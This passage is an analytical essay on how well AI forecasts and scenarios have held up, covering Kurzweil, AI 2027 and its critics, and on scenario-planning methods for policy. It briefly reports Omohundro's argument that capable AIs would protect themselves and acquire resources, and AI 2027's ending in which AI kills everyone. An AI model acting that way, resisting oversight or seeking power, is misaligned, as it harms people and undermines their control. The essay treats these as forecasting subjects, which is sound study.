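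Short-range predictions can at least be checked soon. *2025 in AI predictions* collects a number of them with verdicts. It rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Two other predictions were wrong. An AI researcher gave a 60 percent probability that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and a programmer offered to bet up to $100,000 that he would have AGI by the end of the year.

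Armstrong (2017), in *Introduction to the Technological Singularity*, still called the experts' record poor. He did not find this reassuring, because someone who is sure that AI will be safe is also making a prediction, and in his view a very overconfident one.

### Performance and social effects

Forecasters of technology in general have a better record than this. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and source, and found that only two affected its accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when their horizons were short. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Predicted dates were about as likely to be too late as too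 early, so technology does not generally take longer than people expect.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored forecasts that several writers made in the 1990s about the armed forces of 2020. They found the forecasts quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects.

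In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues split his description of 2009 into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments, rating the statement true in 27 percent of them, weakly true in 15 percent, weakly false in 14 percent and false in 32 percent. In the rest, they could not classify the statement.

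That makes 42 percent right, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive because many of the statements were specific. It is hard to tell whether it is impressive without knowing how many of the statements a sensible person in 1999 would have taken for granted. Kurzweil's own count, from a review he commissioned, was 102 right out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that readers should trust his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, more than his judgement, since he seemed to learn little from his misses.

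Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate the further ahead he looked. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reports that 34 volunteers scored his 105 statements about 2019 and found 12 percent true, another 12 percent weakly true, and 52 percent false. Several of the clearest failures concerned virtual reality. He had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images realistic enough to fool a person about who was in the room, along with a convincing artificial sense of touch. The volunteers gave him most credit for predicting that there would still be an underclass, and that people would use very strong encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did. He often correctly predicted that computers would get much better but misjudged how people would use them.

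A forecaster can also get most of a trend model right and still get the date wrong because of one number. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when there would be enough computing power to train an AI that could transform the economy. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later worked on AI 2027, reviewed her forecast. According to his review, as quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30 percent more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243. She had based her figure largely on a single study of progress on an easier task, and had said it was the number she was least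 sure of.

### Methods

Predictions of the route are scarcer than predictions of the date, and most of the early ones look bad.

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a two-month summer study at Dartmouth College, and their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. They assumed that researchers could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected significant progress that summer on at least one of several problems, which included using language, forming abstractions and self-improvement. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable AI prediction of its day, because the four knew more about computers than almost anyone, had a good record of reducing hard problems to simple models, and had broken the task into parts. They were wrong by decades, and also wrong about the method, at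 least for language. Computers now write fluent English because engineers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without anyone having produced the precise description that the proposal assumed.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, did much better. In *Alchemy and AI*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965, he argued that researchers kept mistaking early successes for steady progress. He pointed to the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the unconscious work involved in recognising objects, all of which did hold the field back for a long time. But although he correctly identified why one method would fail, he assumed that there was no other. He claimed that nothing could yet be done directly towards building an intelligent machine, and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital devices. By 2014 digital computers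 had already beaten the best humans at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and they have gone much further since.

Searle's Chinese Room argument (1980) concerns whether a program could truly understand anything, and sets no limit on what a program could do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew a prediction about the route from the intuition behind it. They reasoned that anyone who shares the intuition should expect a team building with brain-like components to do better than an otherwise equal team writing ordinary software. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge the prediction. As of October 2026, the evidence favours the software team, since the strongest systems are software running on digital chips, although their neural networks are loosely inspired by the brain.

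Vinge's guess in 1993 that Intelligence Amplification would be much easier than pure AI has also fared poorly. Nobody has become superhumanly intelligent through an implant, a network or an improved brain. A programmer with an AI assistant could count as an amplified human, since Vinge did have human-computer teams in mind, but the measured amplification is modest. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers slower. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in coding, but the developers in METR's trial had also believed that the tools were helping them. Whatever its size, this amplification followed from progress in AI, so AI can hardly have been the harder of the two.

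Bostrom did better in his 2014 book. He thought superintelligence might plausibly come first through AI, doubted that brain-computer interfaces would produce it, and didn't expect emulation to succeed within about fifteen years. All of this still looks right. But he was writing 21 years after Vinge, when neural networks were already winning image recognition contests. His three kinds of AI also don't match what happened very neatly, because today's systems combine an idea borrowed from the brain with brute computing force, which he had listed as separate paths. Hanson expected emulations to come first, but they haven't arrived yet.

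These verdicts are provisional, because no route has yet produced superintelligence, and the leading route can still run into an obstacle that a slower one doesn't face.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to make a prediction that didn't depend on the route. He argued that almost any sufficiently capable AI would seek to protect itself, keep its goals and acquire resources, because doing so helps with nearly any goal. Armstrong and colleagues found this convincing as a warning that an AI could behave this way, but thought he hadn't supplied enough assumptions to show that AIs very likely would.

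### "What 2026 Looks Like"

A detailed scenario is a harder test than any of these because its writer has to predict dates, abilities, methods and social effects together, and in a particular order. Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the few people who have tried it, and he has done it twice.

Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It describes 2022 to 2026 year by year, as realistically as he could. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "he got it all right", then lists three exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had expected mid-2024. An AI first beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, when he had expected 2025. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't materialise. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective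 as he feared.

Both mistimed events happened sooner than he expected, one by about two years and the other by about three. The propaganda prediction was about how people would use the technology and how others would react, and Kurzweil also did worst on predictions of this kind.

Alexander gave the verdict on Astral Codex Ten while introducing a new scenario he had co-written with Kokotajlo, so an independent count would be useful. It is also hard to say how much credit each correct prediction deserves. If everyone who followed the field closely in 2021 already expected bigger models and a struggle over chips, then predicting them shows that Kokotajlo was well informed, but not that he had foresight. The fair comparison would be with other detailed scenarios from the same year, but there are hardly any.

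### AI 2027

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, then left and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Alexander and Eli Lifland, who has an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *AI 2027* draws on trend extrapolations, expert comments, Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and tabletop exercises in which people played the main actors. It has five research appendices. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen announced the scenario, they said it was highly uncertain and that they hoped it would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

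The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain concentrates on systems that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat its American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent. In March 2027 it gets a superhuman coder, a system that can do the programming for AI research as well as the best people, but much faster and more cheaply. The systems then do more and more of the research themselves, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. The story splits into two endings, one in which the companies race on and the AI kills everyone, and another in which they slow down and people survive.

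This is a claim about the route as well as the date. The route runs from language-model agents through automated coding and automated research to superintelligence, and it does not require emulated brains, implants or improved humans.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview, Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks it worthwhile to work through specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. The dates came from Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, the authors' medians were somewhat later than 2027, which they noted in a footnote on the front page. One of its authors commented under *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic's list of much more modest expectations, that AI 2027 had been roughly his 80th percentile for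 aggressiveness, meaning he thought there was about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly.

### The model behind the date

One appendix modeled when the superhuman coder would arrive, and this model has drawn the most detailed criticism of the project. A computational physicist read the model's code and published a long critique in June 2025.

The model starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80 percent success rate, the best systems had a horizon of about 15 minutes when the forecast began. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks, and Lifland thought it would need ten years. The forecasters put about 40 percent probability on the horizon growing exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, and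 about 40 percent on it growing "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

If $H_0$ is the starting horizon, $T_0$ the time the first doubling takes and $\alpha$ the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon after time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when $t$ reaches $T_0/\alpha$. The first doubling took 4.5 months in the model's central estimate and $\alpha$ was 0.1, so this happens 45 months after the start, whatever the starting horizon. The curve takes about 29 months to reach a six-week horizon (240 working hours) from 15 minutes, and about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, a starting point sixty billion times lower. An ordinary exponential with the same first doubling would take about 45 months from 15 minutes and 17 years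 from 15 nanoseconds.

So a good part of the early date came from the choice of curve. The best argument offered for the curve was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic doubted this for systems that learn from examples, because they have plenty of examples of short tasks but few of year-long ones.

He also objected that even the model's "exponential" curve bent upwards, because the forecasters added a separate speed-up for AI helping with AI research. Projected backwards, that speed-up implied that AI research had become more than 50 percent faster since 2022, whereas one of the forecasters put the true gain from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent. The forecasters' preferred method began with a curve fitted to a benchmark of research engineering, but the simulation used their own estimates instead of that curve.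 The team had also circulated a graph as the scenario's predicted path, although the model had not produced it.

His most general point was that eleven data points were too few to show which curve was right. He fitted two curves with three parameters each, and both matched the points closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked him, paid him a $500 bounty for finding errors, and promised to correct several of them. They kept their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They first replied that the critique didn't move their overall median much, but later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes might. A revised model that Lifland had been preparing had a median of 2030.

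They also asked what better model people should use, since anyone who plans for the future relies on some forecast. The critic answered that people should make plans that would hold up under very different rates of progress. Both positions seem reasonable, but they concern different claims. A crude model may be enough to show that 2027 couldn't be ruled out, but it would take a good deal more to persuade people to reorganise their careers around that year.

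### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario in February 2026. They calculated a pace for each quantitative prediction, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

Some of the individual results:

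| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

If events moved at 65 percent of the story's speed, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Some of their own median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later, while Lifland expected full automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years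 after that. Both said their expected dates had moved later during 2025.

The 65 percent depends on several choices, which they explained. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so they averaged within categories first and got between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. To their credit, they chose the method that gave the lower score. Their 65 percent is far below Kurzweil's 102 out of 108.

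Time horizons pose a different difficulty, because the result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace predicted by the curve that the team had published, a clear miss, but that was the graph the critic had complained about. Measured against a central path from the actual model, one that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, progress ran at 1.04, slightly faster than predicted. An outside grader would probably have used the published curve, since readers had seen no other.

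A reviewer at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected in 2026 that the 65 percent mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. He thought the most important prediction was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, which scored only 17 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17 percent was misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had believed uplift was 1.20 in April 2025 and expected it to reach 1.40 by the end of the year, but later decided that it had really risen from 1.03 to 1.23. Uplift would have grown by 0.20, as they predicted, but 1.23 is only 15 percent of the way from 1.20 to 1.40. Kokotajlo said that something like this had happened, and that they had misjudged the level of uplift but had been roughly right about how fast it would grow.

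If so, the low score shouldn't count as evidence that progress is stalling. But it does show how little anyone knows about uplift, which the scenario depends on. Lifland described it as something they can't observe directly and have to guess, and METR's trial and Anthropic's survey disagree even about coding. If a scenario begins with AI already speeding up its own development when the real effect was close to nil, it starts further along its route than the world was. Other measures have improved since February. Lifland wrote in the same exchange that company revenues had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations had roughly caught up with it.

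Comparing predictions with those of other forecasters helps more than any absolute score. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey on AI progress in 2025 whose respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. The actual score was 81 percent. The respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* overestimated the benchmark score too, but its revenue prediction was better than the survey's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a whole not to change their views much because they overshot. It also notes that two people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when human-level AI will come, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

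Some of the scenario's predictions were too easy to count for much. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that the scenario's account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. Other predictions can't be scored yet. A commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* remarked that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it really has the goals its makers intended, until something goes wrong.

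The most important limit is that, until 2027, the story describes companies building larger data centres and selling better software, and many people who reject its ending would have predicted something similar. The reviewer at Second Thoughts argued that believers in an intelligence explosion and their opponents make similar predictions about the period before AI becomes very powerful. Lifland disagreed, and expects careful observers to find evidence before then. Uplift is the obvious measure to check, since the two sides expect it to change differently once AI can do most of the coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario had it reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026, and they doubted that even a full year's evidence would settle whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

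## What scenarios are used for

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* as a forecast because it contained dates and numbers. Most people who write scenarios for governments and companies don't want their scenarios graded this way. They write several at once, know that at most one can come true as written, and often refuse to say how likely each one is. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the scenarios are used, because only some uses require a scenario to be fairly likely.

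### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, did much to turn the scenario into a working method in the 1950s. He wanted officials to think through how two countries might stumble into a nuclear war, fight it and end it, something nobody had experienced. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that a scenario should explain step by step how a situation might come about, and show what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. A scenario can serve both purposes even if the situation is improbable.

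Pierre Wack made the method famous in business while working for the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s. In two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, he recalled that his team's first scenarios had been useless because they merely combined the obvious uncertainties and gave managers no better idea what to do. The team then looked for things that were already bound to happen. Wack compared this to seeing heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin and predicting floods downstream a few days later. He concluded that the oil-exporting countries would soon have the power and a reason to hold back production, so the steady growth that Shell's managers expected could not continue. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and business writers have credited Shell ever since with adapting faster than its rivals.

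Wack's scenarios contained a forecast. He was quite sure a break was coming, and used the scenarios to make managers take it seriously.

In *Scenario Planning: A Tool for Strategic Thinking* (1995), the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker set out a procedure that other firms could follow. Planners list the trends they are confident about and the uncertainties that matter most, build a few contrasting stories from them, check each for consistency, and ask how their plans would do in each. He recommended this mainly to correct overconfidence and tunnel vision.

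Vinge (2005) gave much the same advice to computer engineers at the USENIX conference. He told them not to believe any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any "single grand projection", and to work out a variety of credible scenarios instead. He admitted that these would not cover every possible surprise, but hoped they would leave people more flexible than relying on one vision of the future.

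### Checking the steps

A scenario can help a writer check whether a claim about the future is coherent. For example, someone who thinks the singularity may never happen has to explain what would stop it while computers keep getting faster. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) offers an explanation, although Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

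Vinge supposed that programmers never figure out how to write the necessary software. Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until people have to abandon them. Demand for faster computers drops because nobody can use them properly, so manufacturers improve them more slowly. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, then fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research in materials science stagnates too, partly for lack of new computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving, which leaves people with very good entertainment and very large databases that they can't properly exploit. He called the early years of this world the "Age of Failed Dreams".

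This scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. It raises the possibility that customers might lose interest, which a forecaster who looks only for physical limits to Moore's law would miss. But its steps do need to be ones that could really follow from one another, and a writer can easily skip over a gap without noticing.

Scenarios can also bring out considerations that nobody had thought of. In 1998, Vinge suggested an exercise for this purpose. The writer imagines that it is 2050 and that none of the events Vinge predicted have happened, then writes an essay on why it was obvious all along that they couldn't. Vinge expected most analysts in that world to say it had been obvious. The exercise makes a believer look for the best reason he might be wrong. When Vinge tried it, he came up with a law of software that would have prevented the singularity.

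Scenarios can help outside readers spot a writer's questionable assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, drafted a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and showed them to about 20 experts. The drafts assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some experts thought the two countries might settle into a long rivalry without fighting, so the Centre gave its arms race scenario two endings. The experts would probably not have raised this objection to an abstract statement that an arms race would be dangerous.

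### Signposts

To name signposts, a writer needs at least two scenarios that differ in something people can observe before the outcome is settled. The contradictions between Vinge's scenarios are therefore an advantage.

Vinge invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" for his essay from 2050. Under this law, the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubles in power every two years, it becomes about a thousand times more powerful in twenty years, but software improves by only ten equal steps. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he called his wording a bungle because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

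He thought programming methods would be a better sign of which scenario was unfolding than system failures, since some failures would happen even on the way to a singularity. If people kept treating the creation of large systems as "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to use non-deterministic, biological approaches to get good performance out of very powerful hardware, he thought a singularity was likely. In that case, he said, the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years might best be described in animal terms. He expected people to trust such systems with lives, as they had trusted animals before.

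By this test, events have moved towards a singularity, since engineers train today's most capable AI systems instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, and then test them to find out what they can do. In 2005, Vinge listed neural nets among his biological models and predicted that programming would become partly a matter of training and teaching. He was a little early, because neural networks were only starting to prove useful in 2013. Ordinary software engineering survives, as he expected it would for projects with a clear specification.

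Whether Murphy's Counterpoint has failed depends on the measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the researchers checked and revised, reports that METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, the computation used to train leading models grew four- to sixfold a year. If the horizon had grown only with the logarithm of computation, it would have gained about the same number of minutes each year, so by this measure software has done far better than Vinge feared. But a language model's loss falls slowly as computation grows, which looks more like the progress he imagined.

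An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the signpost should change someone's mind. Suppose that someone in 1998 thought a singularity and Murphy's Counterpoint equally likely, and gave biological methods a 90 percent chance of taking over under the singularity scenario and a 10 percent chance under Murphy's Counterpoint. Seeing them take over should raise that person's probability of a singularity from 50 to 90 percent.

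But suppose the same person had considered a world where biological methods take over and then level off. If the person gives this world half the probability of no singularity, and biological methods have a 90 percent chance of taking over there too, the same observation raises the probability of a singularity only to about 64 percent. Vinge did not write that scenario in 1998, but many of today's sceptics believe something close to it. They accept that neural networks have been very successful but expect them to need new ideas to match human intelligence. His signpost is therefore good evidence against the failure he described but much weaker evidence for a singularity.

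The symptoms in his 2007 talk can also be compared with events. He expected failed software projects to reduce demand for advanced hardware. Sarma and colleagues report that a few large technology companies are spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, so demand has risen instead. The evidence on another symptom, which he proposed in 1998, is less clear. He thought true and persistent technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving to new sectors, would be a sign that the singularity was developing. According to the RAND review, AI's effects were not yet visible in aggregate economic statistics in early 2026.

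Signposts work best when they include a numerical threshold, because people can still agree on whether anyone has crossed it even if they dispute where it should be. The Centre for Future Generations counts AI research as automated once AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, and counts an openly available model as powerful if its training took more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

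Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose signposts that would trigger a reassessment of their plans, for example when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, or when AI automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against fixing the response in advance, because they think the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these. Without any commitment, people may explain away each signpost as it passes. A promise to reconsider a plan at a stated point seems a sensible compromise, since it is easier to keep than a promise to carry out a particular policy.

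### A few scenarios or a full matrix

Mitchell Porter, another participant in the 1998 debate, proposed a systematic way to avoid leaving scenarios out. He suggested collecting all the singularity scenarios, including those where it doesn't happen, and looking for the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption becomes a question, which forms one axis of a matrix. Every scenario then has a cell, and an empty cell represents a kind of scenario nobody has developed yet.

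Vinge replied that some scenario work benefits from concentrating on three or four scenarios, with a few wildcards. For something like the singularity, he found Porter's "spreadsheet" attractive and said a science-fiction writer would find stories in almost every cell. In 2005, however, he used only four scenarios. He based three of them on whether exponential growth in hardware collapses, levels off, or continues long enough to produce superhuman minds. The fourth was a wildcard about governments using computers to enforce the law everywhere.

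A matrix built from ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 cells, and one built from twenty has more than a million. Nobody can write or read that many stories, so in practice people build a matrix and then discard most of it.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office built its 2023 scenarios. The office chose five uncertainties about AI, such as capability and safety, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It tested every outcome against every other and removed the incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 set uses six uncertainties on five-point scales, which give 15,625 possible combinations, and again has five scenarios. They range from Slow Burn, where progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to Take-Off, where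 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters and kept nine that were important and fairly independent of one another. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which makes 512 combinations, and removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios, some with more than one ending.

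The rules for removing combinations can shape the result as much as the questions do. One of the Centre for Future Generations' rules excludes an escalating US–China race without automated AI research, because the Centre doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority until it produced rapid gains. Another excludes worlds where automated research never arrives and nobody has solved alignment at high levels of capability, because alignment matters less in worlds without automated research. These two rules alone remove 192 of the 512 combinations, all of them worlds without automated AI research. Such worlds fall from half of all combinations to a fifth of those that remain.

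The first rule is also debatable, because governments can start a race when they merely expect automated research. The Centre openly left out other combinations for reasons unrelated to likelihood. It excluded a world where powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse is more relevant to policy. This is a good reason if the aim is to help policymakers prepare, but it means that counting the scenarios in such a set is not a sound way to estimate what will probably happen.

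Agreement between sets of scenarios isn't strong evidence either, because the people who work on them talk to one another and may share the same blind spots. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which range from stalled to accelerated progress. Hobbs and Docherty had also contributed to the Centre's scenarios, as had Kokotajlo and Lifland, and RAND thanks Kokotajlo for comments on its review.

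A writer must also decide how specific to make each scenario. The Government Office for Science made its scenarios "deliberately broad" so that every department can use them, and says that the real future will include elements of each. This makes the scenarios hard to refute but limits their use. For an official designing unemployment benefits, a scenario that specifies how many jobs are lost and when is more useful than one that says only that AI progress slows. An official planning an international agreement needs different details, such as whether inspectors could detect a breach.

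A scenario is concrete enough when it specifies the facts the plan depends on. Each added fact makes the scenario less probable, so it is best to add only the ones that matter. The office leaves most of this work to the departments, and encourages them to ask what each scenario would mean for their own area.

### Choosing among plans

People can have good reason to plan for a future they consider unlikely. Vinge thought long-term planning was impractical if the singularity was coming, because events beyond it would be unimaginable. But he thought planning more than fifty years ahead could be very important if it wasn't coming. Long-range planners should therefore study futures without a singularity, even if those futures are not the most likely.

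Vinge described three such futures. In one, the threat of nuclear war returns. In another, population falls peacefully and everyone becomes prosperous. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found this third future much more plausible than the prosperous one. He concluded that self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were humanity's best hope for long-term survival, and thought they would probably matter after a singularity too. A plan that does well in very different futures is called robust.

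Plans usually do well in some futures and badly in others. Suppose a government has three plans for AI and considers three futures, in which progress is fast, slow or stalled. The table gives each plan's loss in each future. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the three plans would produce in that future.

| Plan | Loss if fast | Loss if slow | Loss if stalled | Largest regret |
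|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 0 | 90 |

For example, if progress is fast, plan C loses 100 and plan A loses only 10, so plan C's regret in that scenario is 90. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret chooses plan B. This rule is popular with scenario planners because it doesn't require probabilities.

But the answer depends on which scenarios the planners include. If they leave out the fast future, the largest regrets become 60 for A, 35 for B and 5 for C, so they choose C, which would be a disaster if progress turned out to be fast. If they instead add a strange future where A loses nothing and the other plans lose 70, the rule would have them choose A, however improbable that future is.

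So a rule without probabilities still relies on a judgement of probability, because somebody has to decide which futures are worth including. Rough probabilities are often enough to choose a plan. If the slow future has a probability of 30 percent, plan B has the lowest average loss as long as the probability of the fast future is between about 21 and 55 percent. People whose estimates for the fast future differ widely within that range can still agree on plan B.

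Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should use AI forecasts this way. Defence planners plan for an attack on Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and requires preparation. Their review recommends starting with measures that would help in any future, such as building the technical expertise to evaluate AI systems. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if powerful AI is coming soon, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if it isn't.

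They also give the case against planning too much for an early arrival. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones, and badly designed rules can favour large companies and discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. The argument that it is better to be prepared can justify almost any amount of spending.

The review largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue. It says that long stagnation remains plausible but does not develop a scenario for it. Such an omission can affect the choice between plans, even when planners are careful about the futures they include. In the example above, leaving out the stalled future makes plans A and B equally good, with a largest regret of 15 each.

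### Scenario scrutiny

After *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project began writing a scenario about how the US government should act while AI becomes superhuman. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges people with policy proposals to try to write a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether any actor has an obvious reason to behave differently.

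The weaknesses of many proposals become clear when their supporters try to write scenarios for them. Some have little content, such as a call for democratic and multinational development of AI with no account of who would do what. Others rely on a poor analogy. Retraining displaced workers has helped in the past, but if AI can do all office work and soon learns manual work too, it is unclear what they should train for. A country that tries to beat China to human-level AI may not know what to do with a year's lead.

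The AI Futures Project found one of its mistakes this way. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping to the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed what they thought governments should do now.

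This kind of scrutiny doesn't require the story to be likely, and a story that passes it shows only that the proposal could work. The Project compares the story to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should insist on a blueprint, but it is not a sufficient reason to hire the firm.

A policy's failure depends more on the choice of scenario. The Project argues that making AI companies liable for harm would help little in the world of *AI 2027*, where a company must either continue with a system it can't trust or lose its lead to China. But it accepts that liability might help more if the main danger is criminals misusing AI. A critic of the policy therefore has to show that the *AI 2027* world is likely enough to matter. The Project suggests that supporters of a modest measure find a scenario where it makes a difference, and then ask how much that scenario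 differs from the future they usually expect.

One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, so a plan should not assume that they follow their interests. The AI Futures Project replied that it used the assumption only as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor acts against its incentives, that counts against the plan, unless someone can explain why the actor would do so. Another reader thought many scenarios fail because nobody in them has the authority to order or enforce a pause.

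Objections this specific are useful in themselves. A claim that a particular company will keep a particular system running in a particular month is easier to dispute than a claim that AI will be dangerous. A scenario can be useful in this way without being probable, but readers need to know which details matter. The AI Futures Project concedes that this is hard to see in a story, since no one wants to read that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It recommends footnotes and supplements, but *AI 2027* had plenty of both and many people still took its title for a confident prediction.

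### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

There is much less evidence on this than the method's popularity suggests. Shell is the standard success story, but it is only one company, much of the account comes from Wack, and we would probably never have heard of him if oil prices had stayed low.

A few researchers have tried to test the method. Schoemaker reported experiments in 1993 in which people tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. That is an improvement if their earlier ranges were too narrow, as they usually are, but it doesn't show that people made better choices. *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, 2001) compared British firms that used scenario planning with firms that didn't, and found mixed results. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because well-run firms may be more likely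 to take up the method. Meissner and Wulf avoided this problem in 2013 with an experiment on management students. Scenario planning made the students less influenced by how a problem was worded and improved the quality of their decisions, though the exercise had none of the long-term consequences of a real decision.

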